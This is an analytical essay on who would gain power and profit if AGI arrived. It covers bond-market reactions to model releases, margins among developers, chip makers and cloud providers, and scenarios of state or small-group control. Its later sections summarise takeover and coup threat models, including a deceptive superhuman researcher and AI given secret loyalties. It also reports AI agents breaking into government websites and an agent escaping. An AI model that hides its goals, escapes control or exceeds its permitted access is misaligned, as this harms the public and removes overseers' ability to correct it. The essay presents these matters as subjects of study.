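Researchers can avoid some of these problems by averaging over many events, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. Averaging nine independent events, for example, cuts the noise to a third. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) used this method to study US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Bonds suit the question because a technology that transformed the whole economy should affect interest rates as well as the shares of a few companies.

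The standard theory connects interest rates to how much richer people expect to become. Leaving uncertainty aside, it gives

r ≈ ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1 and investors raise their forecast of growth from 2% to 3% a year, the interest rate rises by one percentage point. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The same goes for people who fear that AI will kill everyone, so that fear should raise rates too. Greater uncertainty about growth works the other way, because people save more as a precaution.

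Andrews and Farboodi found that both the average and median responses were a fall in yields. The movements were largest for long-term bonds, and yields stayed lower for weeks. Yields also fell on corporate bonds and inflation-protected Treasury bonds, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation. In their model, this means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or near-limitless abundance, had become less likely. Greater uncertainty did not seem to explain the fall.

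This result is odd if each release brought transformative AI closer. One explanation is that the study measures how each release compared with expectations, so yields could fall after an impressive model if investors had expected an even better one. Two years also include only a limited number of major releases, and a lot of other economic news could also have affected yields over a window of several weeks.

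On the day of Astra's launch, the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.79% to 4.77%, and the two-year yield fell further, from 4.39% to 4.34%. Andrews and Farboodi, by contrast, found larger movements in long-term bonds. A likelier cause of the September fall, reported by Veiga, was a Federal Reserve governor's remarks that day suggesting the central bank was less likely to raise rates.

### Customers

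OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. OpenAI staggered the release because of the model's hacking abilities. No customer is known to have gained or lost a right because Brockman mentioned AGI.

Astra's abilities may matter more to them. Until recently, an AI agent usually needed a purpose-built connection to each program it used, and the program's maker could refuse to provide one. Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse, much as a person does. Brockman called this "almost this universal connector" in the Stratechery interview. If it works reliably, software companies will find it harder to control which AI their customers use with their products, and will lose some bargaining power to model developers.

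He also said that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing detailed instructions to show its models how to work inside the company, and that some of these now made Astra perform worse. This could weaken those developers, because customers who have written similar instructions may find that they no longer need them. They would then have less to lose by switching to a competitor's model.

### Regulators

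No regulator is known to have acted because of the AGI claim. Constantin reports Brockman's statement that the US government requested no changes after its voluntary review of Astra. California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack concerns what OpenAI's agents did in July, not the AGI claim.

The "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's own preparedness framework did affect the launch. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Once OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach it, the company slowed the release to add safety tests, and it later blocked the most advanced hacking abilities in both versions it released. OpenAI made this judgment itself, as its board had once done under the AGI clause. But evaluators can test for the abilities the threshold describes, and applying it delayed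 the release and reduced OpenAI's sales.

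## Scenarios for how profits divide among developers, cloud providers and chip makers

Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 changed no contract. A system that could do most people's work would still earn a great deal of money, whatever anyone called it, and analysts disagree about who would keep that money. *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a paper on AI markets and US national security, divides the industry into infrastructure (chips and data centres), models, and applications. Developers make the models, but they have to get computing power from other companies and reach customers who often already buy software from someone else.

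Most of this work describes the AI market in general, so applying it to AGI takes some extrapolation. But Korinek and Vipra (2024) consider AGI directly in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They point out that if AI could perform any cognitive task a person can, the market for models "would be the entire economy".

### Why the scarcest input earns the most

Suppose customers want 100 hours of AI work and will pay up to $10 for each. An hour of work requires an hour of computing, which costs $2 to supply, and the use of a model, which costs the developer almost nothing after training. That leaves a margin of $8 an hour to divide.

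In this example, customers pay $10 for the work a model does with an hour of computing. If several developers have equally good models but only 60 hours of computing are available, fewer than they want, each would rather pay $9 an hour and make $1 than have nothing to sell, so they bid the price up to almost $10. If computing is plentiful and only one model is good enough for the work, computing costs $2 an hour and the model's developer keeps the other $8.

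| What is scarce | Hours sold | Price of computing | Price to customers | Who keeps the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 60 | About $10 | $10 | Owners of computing, $480 |
| A good enough model | 100 | $2 | $10 | The developer, $800 |
| Access to customers | 100 | $2 | $10 | The distributor, $800 |
| Nothing | 100 | $2 | $2 | Customers, $800 |

The developer with the best model can still make a profit when computing is scarce. If customers would pay $12 an hour for the leader's model and $10 for anyone else's, the leader can outbid its competitors by paying the owners of computing just over $10 an hour, and keep a little under $2. Its profit is limited to the extra amount customers will pay for its model over the next best one.

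The margin can also move suddenly. In the example, the owners of computing can charge almost $10 when 99 hours are available, but they start to undercut each other when 101 are. Real prices would change more gradually, because some customers value the work more than others.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, uses similar reasoning to trace market power to the structure of that chain. It also warns against inferring market power from market share alone, since a company may win more customers by being more efficient.

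### The leading developer keeps the gains

In Korinek and Vipra's version of this scenario, the leader benefits from an "intelligence feedback loop", in which it uses its better internal models to build the next model faster than its competitors can. If the leader is three months ahead and its models let it progress 50% faster than its nearest competitor, its lead will grow to nine months after a year, because it will have made 18 months of progress at the competitor's pace. The lead stops growing if further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

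The cost of training also favours a few large developers. As each generation of models costs more to train, a market of a given size can support fewer companies. However, Korinek and Vipra note that the market is growing too, and that it is unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) gives a different reason for expecting developers to profit most. Anyone can rent broadly similar chips, so competition holds down the return on computing, but a trained model and its brand are hard to reproduce, so developers can charge a markup. The paper acknowledges that this describes the market investors are betting on, not current profits, and that the markup depends on the market staying concentrated.

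The leading developer and its shareholders, who include cloud providers, would gain. Other developers would lose, and so would any company that had to buy from the leader on the leader's terms. The leader might also earn more than usage fees. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) gives the example of a developer whose model helps to discover a drug, and which might receive royalties or part-ownership on top of usage fees.

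Anthropic's plans depend on something like this scenario. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to improve AI, and reports Anthropic's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

Investors seem willing to pay for that possibility. Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on 19 November 2026, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Analysts at the investment bank Needham set a price target of $150 a share (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). At that price, Anthropic would be worth about $2.7 trillion.

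To justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need to earn roughly $207 billion a year ten years from now. This assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, which would require the company to be worth about $5.2 trillion by then, and that its shares would trade at 25 times earnings. It ignores dividends and new shares. At a 30% profit margin, Anthropic would need roughly $690 billion in annual revenue, ten times its current rate. Earning that much would be hard if competitors could match each model within a few months.

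Anthropic's recent results are mixed evidence for a growing lead. Its revenue rose 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after rising 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes some of the slowdown to Anthropic's models becoming less competitive in practice, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If one developer can lose ground to another within a quarter, neither yet has a compounding lead.

Earlier leads did not last either. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred the top-ranked model to the second only about 55% of the time. But public rankings leave out the models that developers keep for their own research, which matter most for the feedback loop.

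Declaring AGI would not speed up the loop. It might help a developer raise money and hire researchers, but a developer that really was pulling ahead might prefer to say nothing, since an announcement would give competitors and governments a reason to respond.

### Owners of chips and data centres keep the gains

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that developers are in a weak position because their customers can switch instantly and their suppliers each have a monopoly in their part of the chain. It calls the belief that the best model captures the value "the wrong bet". In this scenario, developers would have to bid for scarce capacity, and most of their revenue would go to chip makers and data centre owners. AGI would make the shortage worse at first, because customers could ask for millions more hours of AI work within weeks, while new chip factories take years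 to build.

The chip market was already highly concentrated in 2024. Korinek and Vipra cite a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. They expected access to computing to remain a bottleneck for some years.

Recent results fit that prediction fairly well. The Nvidia figures below come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and the Anthropic figures come from Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

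| | Nvidia, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Anthropic, quarter to 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 20% | 47% |
| Margin | 74.8% (gross) | 15% (adjusted operating) |
| Profit or loss | $65.3 billion net income | $567 million operating loss |

The two margins measure different things, since a gross margin leaves out research and administrative costs, while Anthropic's adjusted figure leaves out share-based pay and some charitable charges. Even so, Nvidia's net income was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue.

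Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts these commitments at $5 billion, or nearly 30% of the quarter's revenue. The bottleneck example predicts this outcome for a developer that needs more computing immediately.

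OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, made up of payments for computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue. At that rate, a year's payments would be about three times OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025. OpenAI's sales have grown very quickly, or its investors are paying part of the bill, or probably both.

Other figures count against this scenario. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic earned only about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If the owners of computing were taking nearly all the margin, this ratio could not have risen so much. However, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin then fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter.

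Long contracts can also protect a developer from a shortage. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If AGI made computing far more valuable, Anthropic would still pay the agreed price for the capacity it had reserved and could keep the extra value. If demand fell short, it would still owe most of the money. About $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

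Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion. He thought this could drop to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on AI resources before 2031 and revenue did not keep up. MarketWatch reports that Anthropic has $447.5 billion of commitments due by the end of 2030, so it would have to spend over $152.5 billion more than that to pass his threshold.

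Anthropic is also trying to own more of the scarce computing hardware it needs by buying chips and equipping data centres that other companies operate. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research thought the company had used capital efficiently so far, but that this change would test that efficiency. Anthropic would no longer pay a cloud provider's markup on the equipment, but it would still need a chip maker.

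Cloud providers are in a weaker position than Nvidia because they too have to buy chips, and they face new competitors. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre sales to specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. The same figures imply that sales to the largest cloud companies grew by about 70%, to $60.1 billion. Amazon and Google can partly defend themselves by making their own chips.

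The shortage may not last. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) predicts that chip margins will shrink as supply catches up, because used chips compete with new ones. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall slightly next quarter, to between 71% and 72%. But it expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026), so its total profit could keep rising while its margin falls.

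Chip makers and cloud providers could gain from a declaration of AGI even if it were false. If developers and their investors believed that AGI had arrived, they would compete to reserve more computing capacity, and Nvidia would keep the proceeds from chips it had already sold even if the AGI disappointed. Nvidia therefore had a commercial interest in its then chief executive's post that "AGI has arrived". The shortage of capacity would last, however, only if AI did enough useful work to pay for the chips.

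### Rivals and open-weight models catch up

The third scenario is the best for customers. When companies sell nearly identical products, each can win the others' customers by charging slightly less, until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the market for models was close to it in 2024. The market might stay that way if several developers reached AGI at about the same time, or if someone released an equally capable open-weight model.

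*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a capabilities index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

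The gap depends on when you measure it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The gap shows no clear sign of closing from one release to the next. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, at 71 days behind on release and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, with open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and the best open model costing 60% as much as the leading closed model. Mozilla calculated that this lag let closed models complete tasks about 1.74 times as long, and that either kind would be adequate for tasks under eight hours.

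A lag of a few months would matter more if progress sped up. Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 reflects closed models doubling the length of task they can handle every 5.5 months. If they doubled it every two months, a 4.4-month lag would raise the ratio to about 4.6. A developer whose AGI speeds up its own research could therefore become much more valuable than its imitators, even if its lead in months stayed the same.

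Customers already have many alternatives. According to the OECD, the number of developers working on language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. They also report that Fireworks, which runs open models for other companies, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume has probably grown since.

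So far, the effect on prices has been modest. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, according to Nolan. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so lower prices removed about a tenth of the growth Anthropic would otherwise have had. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year when cheaper models were only months behind. Many customers evidently think a few months' lead is worth paying for, at least for work where mistakes are expensive.

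If the lead stopped being worth much, developers with large computing commitments would lose the most. Customers would gain, and so would software companies that buy access to models. Chip makers and cloud providers could still do well, because open models also need computing power. Amazon can charge for computing whichever model its customers choose, which helps explain why it would give away a model like Ergo. Korinek and Vipra explained Meta's release of its Llama models similarly, noting that Meta earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models.

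A declaration of AGI would not stop prices from falling. If a competitor could match the system three months later at a lower price, the developer could charge a premium for about three months. The developer's extra profit would depend on how quickly others could reproduce the capability and how much customers would pay not to wait.

### Companies with existing customers keep the gains

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that "value does not reside in models". A customer can switch models by changing a few lines of code, but leaving a cloud provider is much harder because the customer may have to move enormous amounts of data and rebuild systems that depend on the provider's other services. Government customers also need a provider with security certifications, which can take years to obtain. In this scenario, Microsoft, Amazon and Google would buy or build whichever models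 they needed and keep most of the margin because they controlled access to customers.

Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that Microsoft and Google were already adding AI to their office software. Customers may benefit when one company supplies both the model and the software, since there is one markup instead of two. But *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the company, while saving the licence fee, may be unable to switch if a new developer's model would suit it better. Suppose the company saves $2 per user by relying on its own model, and a competitor then releases one worth $5 more to each user. The company would be $3 per user worse off than if it had stayed free to switch.

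Microsoft's looser agreement with OpenAI since April 2026 reduces that risk. If several developers are roughly equal, Microsoft can make them compete for a place in its products. If only one has AGI, that developer can demand most of the margin. Microsoft's best protection is then its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, which helps only if that developer is OpenAI.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that distribution is valuable. It risked a legal battle with Microsoft so that Amazon could sell its Frontier platform. It probably wouldn't have done so if businesses were happy to buy everything directly from OpenAI. On the other hand, Anthropic has gained large customers quickly. Tully reports that 11,900 businesses each bring it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

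The largest companies rely on more than distribution. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) found that many of the biggest AI companies, particularly American and Chinese ones, are expanding into several layers of the supply chain. Amazon owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, designs chips, rents out data centres, and released the leading American open-weight model. It would stand to gain in each of the four scenarios, though less in any one of them than a company that had invested everything in that outcome.

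While the AGI clause stood, a declaration could have hurt Microsoft badly by cutting it off from new models for its products. AGI's capabilities now matter far more than a declaration, and they could hurt distributors by making it easier for customers to leave. Moving a company's data and rebuilding its software are expensive mainly because they take skilled people a long time, and an AGI might do much of that work cheaply. Security certifications would probably protect the cloud providers for longer, because a competitor would still have to wait for governments to grant them.

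## Scenarios in which one developer or a government takes control

If one developer's lead kept growing, its systems might outdo every competitor and government at research, hacking and military planning. Whoever gave those systems orders would have power that no contract had assigned. Forecasters disagree about whether a company, a state or a few individuals would hold this power. In most of their scenarios, control shifts because of what the systems can do, and a public declaration of AGI comes late or not at all.

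### A company pulls ahead and the state steps in

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote the best-known scenario of this kind, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind:

1. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research and uses each new one internally first. By early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 they triple it.
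2. China, short of chips and about six months behind, merges its best researchers into one group. It then steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model.
3. American officials, afraid of losing the race, give OpenBrain more and more support.
4. By mid-2027 AI does most of OpenBrain's research. It produces Agent-4, a superhuman researcher that pretends to share the company's goals.
5. A committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

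In one ending of *AI 2027*, development continues and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the more hopeful ending, the government merges the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers help the company build a superintelligence that obeys the committee's handful of members. According to the scenario's summary, this gives them "power over the fate of humanity".

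OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, when competitors are about to match a system it has had since January. It already has the president's backing by then, so the announcement changes public opinion more than it changes who is in control.

In November 2025, *AI 2027* added a note that its forecasters had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can consider 2027 more likely than any other year and still expect AGI to arrive after it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant from the same organisation, places two competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

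Some of the original forecasts for 2026 have held up well. The scenario forecast revenue of $35 billion for OpenBrain that year, and Anthropic's reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months. The forecast of OpenBrain's lead has held up less well, at least for models that outsiders can test, because competitors have matched public models within months.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the strongest general reply to these scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because organisations had to change how they worked. On this view, a company with a highly capable model would still have to persuade hospitals, factories and armies to use it, and would face regulators and competitors.

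That is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy would change in a year. It is a weaker reply to the early steps of *AI 2027*, which take place inside one company eager to adopt its own product. The main disagreement is whether faster research alone gives a company power or the company must first deploy its systems widely. Espionage and hacking are the hardest cases for Narayanan and Kapoor because neither requires customers.

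### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the state to take a more direct role. In *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series, he wrote that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He predicted that AI companies would be unable to keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and that officials would conclude no start-up should control something so important to national security. He expected the US government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers working at a secure site.

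Aschenbrenner left open the legal form that government control would take, though people often call his forecast one of nationalisation. He thought the government might work through defence contracts or a joint venture with developers and cloud providers. This could happen without anyone declaring AGI, since officials with security clearances could see the systems for themselves.

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, but Congress did not set one up. The Pentagon came closer to coercion when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, but the dispute ended with the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, as the blogger jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* Aschenbrenner expected the government to bring in the best developers, but a designation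 like that pushes a company away from defence work.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also makes a state project look less likely. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that companies' own boards oversee the audits, and that no public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone.

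The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not passed, so he could still be right. He correctly expected US officials to start asking who should control frontier AI, but so far the government has mostly responded with threats, voluntary reviews and bills.

### Control without ownership

A government can also gain control gradually. *Soft Nationalization*, an analysis written partly in reply to Aschenbrenner, calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project "unrealistic and reductive", partly because the AI industry already has more than $1 trillion in private funding. It instead describes a series of steps in which AI raises a security concern, the government uses the mildest power that deals with it, and each further advance prompts another measure. Export licences, security clearances, government evaluators and priority contracts might together give officials all the control they want, and full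 nationalisation would be a last resort.

In a reply to a reader, *Soft Nationalization* adds that owning frontier AI is not the same as controlling it. President Trump's June 2026 proposal illustrates the difference. He said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and called the idea "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares to the government under a proposed Public Wealth Fund, and that Anthropic was staying out.

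A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. But a government with ordinary shares could not appoint directors, because only the OpenAI Foundation has that right. An official who could block a release would have more control over the technology, even without owning shares.

Adam Thierer opposes both approaches in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every revolution in information technology has produced calls for central management or government ownership. That history is a good reason to be wary of arguments for control, but it doesn't settle the matter, because most earlier technologies could not do the research needed to improve themselves.

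A practical objection may be stronger. jhallard stresses researchers' tacit knowledge, the skills they have never written down. A government that seized a developer's offices would get its computers and model weights, but the researchers might resign, and the weights would lose much of their value within months as competitors advanced. Microsoft faced a similar problem when it prepared to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023. The objection weakens as AI takes over more of the research. In *AI 2027*, a government that controlled Agent-4 would have needed far fewer of OpenBrain's employees.

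Nationalisation could also follow a developer's failure. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), published in August on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, proposes turning the companies into national laboratories if investors abandon them. The government would then be buying cheaply from willing sellers, which would avoid most of the legal difficulty. Developers are vulnerable because frontier models are expensive to train and lose value within months, leaving little time to earn back the cost. But investors have since become more enthusiastic, and briefly valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion in November.

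The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that the outcome in both countries will depend on how officials perceive the risk and how suddenly AI advances. A public declaration of AGI could affect those perceptions. Under soft nationalisation, it would probably speed up the next government measure even if it were false.

### A small group uses AI to seize power

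Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, focuses less on whether a company or a state controls AI than on how few people might control it. Its starting point is that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could replace those people would remove that check.

They identify three dangers. Leaders might staff an army or government with AI that is openly loyal to them. Someone might build AI with secret loyalties. A few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a takeover. In an interview (Wiblin, 2025, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*), Davidson described three ways to use these advantages: subverting an existing army, building a private one, and gradually dismantling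 democratic checks from elected office.

A developer's chief executive could follow this path:

1. The chief executive replaces most of the research staff with AI systems that follow instructions.
2. They order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to them. No employee is involved, so nobody can report it.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor.
4. The armed forces buy robots and weapons that run on these models, which pass the usual tests.
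5. The systems carry out a coup. They may need to control only part of the armed forces, since small forces have succeeded before when others did not intervene.

A developer's plan to take control depends on secrecy at every step after the first, so publicly declaring AGI would hinder it by attracting auditors. A head of state could act more openly, for example by insisting that military AI obey the commander-in-chief and leaving it unclear what happens when an order is illegal.

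The plotters would also have to trust the AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, since few humans would be left to check them. This risk might deter a sensible plotter, but it would not deter an overconfident one, and the public would lose whether the plotter or the AI ended up in control. Görgen reports that in 2026 OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. A company that misses this might also miss a secret loyalty that one of its executives had ordered built into its AI.

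The authors accept that AI would have to be far more capable than it was in 2025, and that the first two dangers require governments and armies to deploy it widely. They recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, build security that even senior executives can't bypass, and share advanced capabilities with several independent institutions. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier.

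They also advise against a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary. This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's forecast and the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. In both, projects are centralised to improve security. Merging the leading projects would help prevent China from stealing a model, but it would also make it easier for one American to misuse it.

### Rival states deter one another

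In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect other countries to intervene before any developer or government can take control. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Suppose the United States tries to build a superintelligence to dominate China. China would lose its independence if the project succeeded, and may be destroyed along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the system. China therefore has a reason to stop the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. The United States knows this and holds back, as China would if the positions were reversed.

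Nobody gains control if deterrence works, but a false declaration of AGI could be very dangerous under these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would lose 100 units if it were dominated and 20 if it attacked and stopped the AGI project. It would expect to lose less by attacking if it thought the project had more than a 20% chance of success. If a boastful announcement raised its estimate from 10% to 30%, China might attack a company that had no AGI.

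Deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing. A better training method could be harder to detect than a missile launch, because it might need no new building and could spread across many data centres. The attacker would also have to guess how far it could go before the victim retaliated. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, raises doubts of this kind about the analogy with nuclear weapons.

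Recent events do little to support the theory. Chinese developers have stayed close enough to American ones that neither country seems about to dominate, and the two governments have moved towards communicating with each other. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

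### Why a leader might keep quiet

A developer with a large lead has good reasons not to announce AGI. An announcement might lead regulators to evaluate the system, and it would show competitors that AGI is achievable and spies where to look. Partners might claim access or money under existing contracts. The developer could also earn more by using the system for research than by renting it out, and if it kept the system secret, it would not need to explain itself to anyone.

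A developer also has good reasons to announce AGI, since the claim can attract investors and researchers, and people like to be first. An example with invented numbers shows how the reasons for and against announcing might balance. Suppose each month of lead is worth $5 billion in extra profit, and an announcement would shorten the developer's lead by up to three months. The developer wants to raise $50 billion, and the announcement would raise its share price by 20%, saving existing shareholders about $8 billion in dilution.

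Announcing would cost the developer $15 billion if it had a nine-month lead, so it should stay quiet. If its lead were only one month, it could lose at most $5 billion, so it should announce. If developers reason like this, public claims of AGI will tend to come from companies whose competitors are close behind. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain waits until its competitors are close behind before announcing. OpenAI's remarks in September 2026 also fit this pattern, since three competitors updated their leading models the same week and OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

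A developer can also get some of the benefit of declaring AGI without doing so. The day before Astra's release, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" (Axios, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Such a promise may excite investors without giving regulators a system to test.

A developer would find it hard to keep AGI secret because employees talk. In January 2025, rumours that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI spread widely on X, and Altman told people to lower their expectations, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*. His denial was probably honest, given the models OpenAI released over the following year. But outsiders could not have distinguished it from a false denial, and AGI still mattered a great deal under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time.

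### The developers' proposals for limits

By September 2026, the heads of the leading developers were publicly asking for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about that summer and that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. According to Goertzel (2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*), Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the idea, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. By early October, a limit on how intelligent models may become was widely discussed at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley (Newton, 2026, *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*).

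On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a limit to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would loosen the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

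OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better.

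Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is harder to dispute than whether a system is AGI. However, comparing a model's score with people's is a poor way to judge its intelligence, because even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word in a 2022 experiment by Buck Shlegeris and colleagues. The score also depends on the text used, so a developer could lower it by training on similar text.

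A limit on perplexity would not account for improvements made after initial training. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around the model. Developers would therefore need to test finished systems too, and would again argue about which test should count.

Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The same gaps weakened OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing. OpenAI does say that in September, after an agent escaped, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

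Amodei published a competing plan the same day. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside each company, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and govern the overall pace of progress. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

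Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The wait is one of the few commitments that apply to a model before its release, but it would only slightly slow the feedback loop that starts the *AI 2027* scenario. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) considers a case in which six more generations of models remain before a critical level of capability. The waits would then add up to 84 days.

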